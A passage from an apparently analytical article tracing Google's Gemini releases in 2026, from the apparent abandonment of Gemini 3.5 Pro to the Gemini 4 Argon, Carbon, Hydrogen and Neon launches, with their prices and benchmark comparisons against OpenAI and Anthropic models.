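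3.8 Flash could tie with Opus at repairing code and still place tenth on the index, because the index also covers much else, including factual knowledge, where small models tend to do worse, and does not take price into account. A company with a thousand routine bugs to fix had good reason to try 3.8 Flash. But people had expected Pro to match the best rival models on the hardest work, and Google still had no model that could.

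### What became of 3.5 Pro

When Google released 3.6 Flash on July 21, it said that 3.5 Pro was in testing with partners and that the company had started "our most ambitious pre-training run yet, for Gemini 4". It no longer gave a release month for 3.5 Pro. The model would come out "as soon as it's ready", according to 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026).

Pichai talked much more about Gemini 4 the next day, on the company's earnings call. An analyst asked how confident he was that Gemini models could stay at the frontier. Pichai acknowledged that Google needed to improve in coding, and said that it wanted to compete "where the frontier will be when Gemini 4 comes out". He added, "For the next generation of frontier, you're going to need much larger base models." In the passages that 9to5Google quotes, he never presents 3.5 Pro as the model that would close the gap.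 If he had expected to release a competitive flagship within weeks, he would probably have mentioned it.

Kan and colleagues declared 3.5 Pro cancelled in August, but Google's website still listed it as "coming soon" on September 3. The label is weak evidence that anyone was still working on the model, since a company can leave a label like that up for months without deciding anything.

After that, 3.5 Pro disappeared from view. Besides having no entry in the release log, it was missing from two other Google pages:

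- A list of the company's model cards, Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, has none for 3.5 Pro. Its latest entry is from November 5.
- In mid-November, Google DeepMind listed nine announcements on its main Gemini page, from 3.6 Flash to Carbon. None was about 3.5 Pro, and the page's table of scores left it out too.

On October 8, Google also retired 3.5 Flash and began redirecting requests for it to 3.6 Flash. If Google had released 3.5 Pro after that, its new flagship would have had the same version number as a retired Flash model.

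None of these pages contains a cancellation notice, and Google's last known statement about the model was that it was in testing. Google most likely gave up on 3.5 Pro between late July and the end of September, when it announced a different flagship. Kan and colleagues were probably right about the outcome, though they may have been early. The exact date made little difference to customers, because from July on Google had stopped giving them a release date to plan around.

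### Argon

Koray Kavukcuoglu began leading DeepMind after Hassabis stepped down in August. On September 30, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced a model for coding, office work and defence against cyberattacks that was "rolling out soon". According to *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026), only a small group of testers had access at first, with a focus on cybersecurity, and Google planned to widen access once it considered the model robust enough.

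Google was more cautious with this announcement than with the one in May, when Pichai promised 3.5 Pro for a particular month while Google was still developing it. This time outsiders were already using the model, and Google set no release date. Thirteen days later, on October 13, Kavukcuoglu opened it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers.

Google listed Argon as generally available from the first day, without a public preview. The previous flagship language model to become generally available was Gemini 2.5 Pro, nearly sixteen months earlier. Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) quotes a Reuters report describing the release as an attempt to regain ground on OpenAI and Anthropic after months of delays.

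Argon cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026), a summary of Google's launch post. The price would rise to $4 and $20 on December 1. In June, Tech Times had estimated $15 and $60 for 3.5 Pro. Argon is a different model, so its price doesn't prove that estimate wrong, but it shows that Google was willing to sell a flagship for far less.

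Gemini 4 came out earlier than forecasters had expected. In July, 9to5Google had guessed November or December based on past releases. FutureSearch's *When will Google ship the flagship version of Gemini 4* gave June 15, 2027 as its best guess, with a 10% chance of a release before March 15. That guess was eight months too late, whereas FutureSearch's forecast for 3.5 Pro had been much too early. FutureSearch had assumed that pre-training started on July 21, but Google said that day only that it had already started, which could mean the day before or months before.

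### Was Argon 3.5 Pro under a new name?

Argon filled the gap left by 3.5 Pro. Google gave it to testers 71 days after announcing the pre-training run and put it on sale 84 days after the announcement. That is very little time to pre-train a large model, post-train it and finish safety reviews.

The July announcement is the best evidence against the idea that Google simply renamed 3.5 Pro as Gemini 4. Google said in it that partners were testing 3.5 Pro while Gemini 4 was still in pre-training. If the two were the same model, partners would have been testing it before its base model was finished. Pichai also said the next day that he was excited by internal progress on Gemini 4, so there were probably already results to look at. An earlier start to the training run would explain the short gap without any renaming.

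Google may still have reused a lot of the work. Training data it had collected for 3.5 Pro's coding would have been just as useful for Argon, and so would the reports from partners. Argon may even have come from an older run than the "most ambitious" one, perhaps from a base model Google had prepared for 3.5 Pro. Google hasn't published anything that supports this or rules it out.

Model cards are of limited help here. Google DeepMind uses them to say when it has built a model on an earlier one, as it did for 3.7 Flash. If it describes a model as new, as it did with Gemini 3 Pro, that would rule out a modified 3.1 Pro, but not a new model that people inside the company had been calling 3.5 Pro until September.

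### Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon

On October 28, Google introduced its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, and described it as its strongest, with particular strengths in cybersecurity and long tasks (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*). Google again gave the model to cybersecurity defenders first and again waited thirteen days before releasing it more widely. On November 10, it opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Consumers needed an AI Ultra subscription, which starts at $100 a month in the United States (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*).

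Gemini 4 Hydrogen followed on November 12 and Gemini 4 Neon on November 18. The table's prices come from Willison (2026), a programmer who tests new models on his blog. The index scores are Artificial Analysis results that Google published in November.

| Model | General release | Input / output price per million tokens | Intelligence Index | Google's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argon | October 13 | $2 / $10; $4 / $20 from December 1 | 50 | Complex coding, agents, mathematics and science |
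| Carbon | November 10 | $2 / $10; $4 / $20 from December 1 | 60 | The hardest long projects and deep research |
| Hydrogen | November 12 | $1.50 / $7.50 | 54 | Speed and efficiency in everyday work |
| Neon | November 18 | $3 / $15 | 61 | Deep reasoning in software, office work and science |

Argon was quickly outdated. A month later, Hydrogen, the cheapest of the four and the one Google gives to free users, scored four points higher than Argon. Google left Argon out of the comparison it published with Neon, and Willison wrote that the announcement "pretends that Argon doesn't exist". From December 1, Argon would cost more than two and a half times as much per token as Hydrogen.

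Prices per token can mislead, though, because Hydrogen has an extra-high reasoning level that Argon lacks. Willison asks every new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle in SVG. Hydrogen's drawing used 5,311 output tokens and cost about 4 cents at the high setting, but used 31,477 tokens and cost 24 cents at extra-high. Argon's drawing at high cost 17 cents. If Hydrogen's index score comes from its highest setting, it may not be much cheaper to run than Argon.

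Willison also wrote that Google was the only lab he knew of that had worked specifically on SVG drawing, so the good drawings in the summer leaks could have come from almost any Gemini model.

The four models also ended the old naming scheme, at least for now, since none of them is called Pro or Flash. In its slide comparing the models, Google labels the prices "1M flat", which probably means one price per token for inputs of up to a million tokens. The 2-million-token window that many websites had expected from 3.5 Pro does not appear on the slide.

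### Had Google caught up in coding?

Google DeepMind published a table in November that set Carbon and Argon beside the best models OpenAI and Anthropic had offered in October. Some of its rows:

| Test | Argon | Carbon | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index v5.0 | 50 | 59 | 57 | 58 | 49 |
| Vals Index v2.2 | 69.2% | 70.4% | 65.0% | 70.2% | – |
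| SWE-sweep (agentic coding) | – | 9.6% | 9.5% | 3.6% | 2.9% |
| FrontierSWE 2 (agentic coding) | 55.0% | 61.2% | 65.5% | 62.3% | 56.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (agentic coding) | 57.1% | 65.2% | 59.1% | 59.6% | 52.0% |
| OSWorld-2.1 (computer use) | 74.7% | 81.5% | 80.9% | 87.2% | 76.8% |
| GraphWalks (long texts) | 84.2% | 96.2% | 71.8% | 66.8% | 65.0% |
| RiemannBench (mathematics) | 76.0% | 72.0% | 72.0% | 69.6% | 65.6% |

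Google released Argon at a low price even though it still lagged in coding, the problem that had held up 3.5 Pro. Argon trailed GPT-6 Astra by more than ten points on FrontierSWE 2 and by two on Terminal-Bench, and it also trailed Opus 5.5 on both.

Carbon did much better. It led Terminal-Bench by more than five points and was about four behind GPT-6 Astra on FrontierSWE 2. Its 0.1-point lead on SWE-sweep is too small to be meaningful. In the full table of seventeen rows, Carbon beat every listed rival on fourteen and tied with one rival on another. Google chose the tests, so the tally makes Carbon look better than it is, but Google did include two tests that Carbon lost, one of them in coding.

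The GraphWalks result is striking because earlier Pro models were so weak with long texts. GraphWalks tests whether a model can trace connections through a network described in 256,000 to 1 million tokens. In a different test at the upper end of that range, Gemini 3.1 Pro found the right passage only about a quarter of the time. The two scores aren't directly comparable, but Google seems to have made its existing context window far more useful.

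Google's claims about the Vals Index, which covers finance, law, tax and coding, show how short these leads are. When Google launched Argon in October, it said the model ranked first. By November, Google's own table had Opus 5.5 a point ahead, even though Opus 5.5 was already on sale when Argon came out. Vals may have tested Opus later or changed the index in the meantime.

Google also reported that its engineers who used Argon in Antigravity submitted over 35% more code written with agents and had to undo nearly a third fewer changes, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model*. If the second figure refers to the number of reversals, the share of changes undone fell by about half. Google said the Chrome team used the model to separate the browser's core handling of web pages from an old folder of about 6 million lines of code, and finished months of work in weeks.

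In May, Pichai had called this kind of job Google's weak point. The evidence is one-sided, since Google picked the examples, and the first engineers to use Argon may have been those who are keen on AI. But a lot of careless code would normally have led to more reversals, and Google reported fewer.

Argon was also cheap to run at its discounted price. Willison reproduced Artificial Analysis's figures for the cost of running its whole index: $2,407 for Argon, $5,324 for GPT-6 Astra, $8,708 for Opus 5.5 and $13,129 for Fable 5.1. The discount ended after seven weeks, and Argon's price doubled. At that price, running the index would cost about $4,800, only slightly less than with Astra, which scored seven points higher.

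### Beside the newest models

Google's comparison was out of date almost immediately. The table listed Claude Fable 5.1, but Willison had already tried Fable 5.2 on November 9, the day before Carbon's general release. A week later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Astra second on the Intelligence Index, behind Fable 5.2, which scored 65.

Neon came out the next day and scored 61, four points behind Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis described it as a small improvement on Carbon at about 17% lower cost per task. The saving is more certain than the improvement. Google had published a score of 59 for Carbon one week and 60 the next, so a one-point difference between Carbon and Neon means very little.

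In August, Kan and colleagues had put Google's chance of having the best model again at zero. Google had not regained first place by mid-November, but in eleven weeks it had risen from tenth place to within a few points of the top. In Google's table, Carbon scored higher on the index than the models OpenAI and Anthropic had been selling a month earlier.
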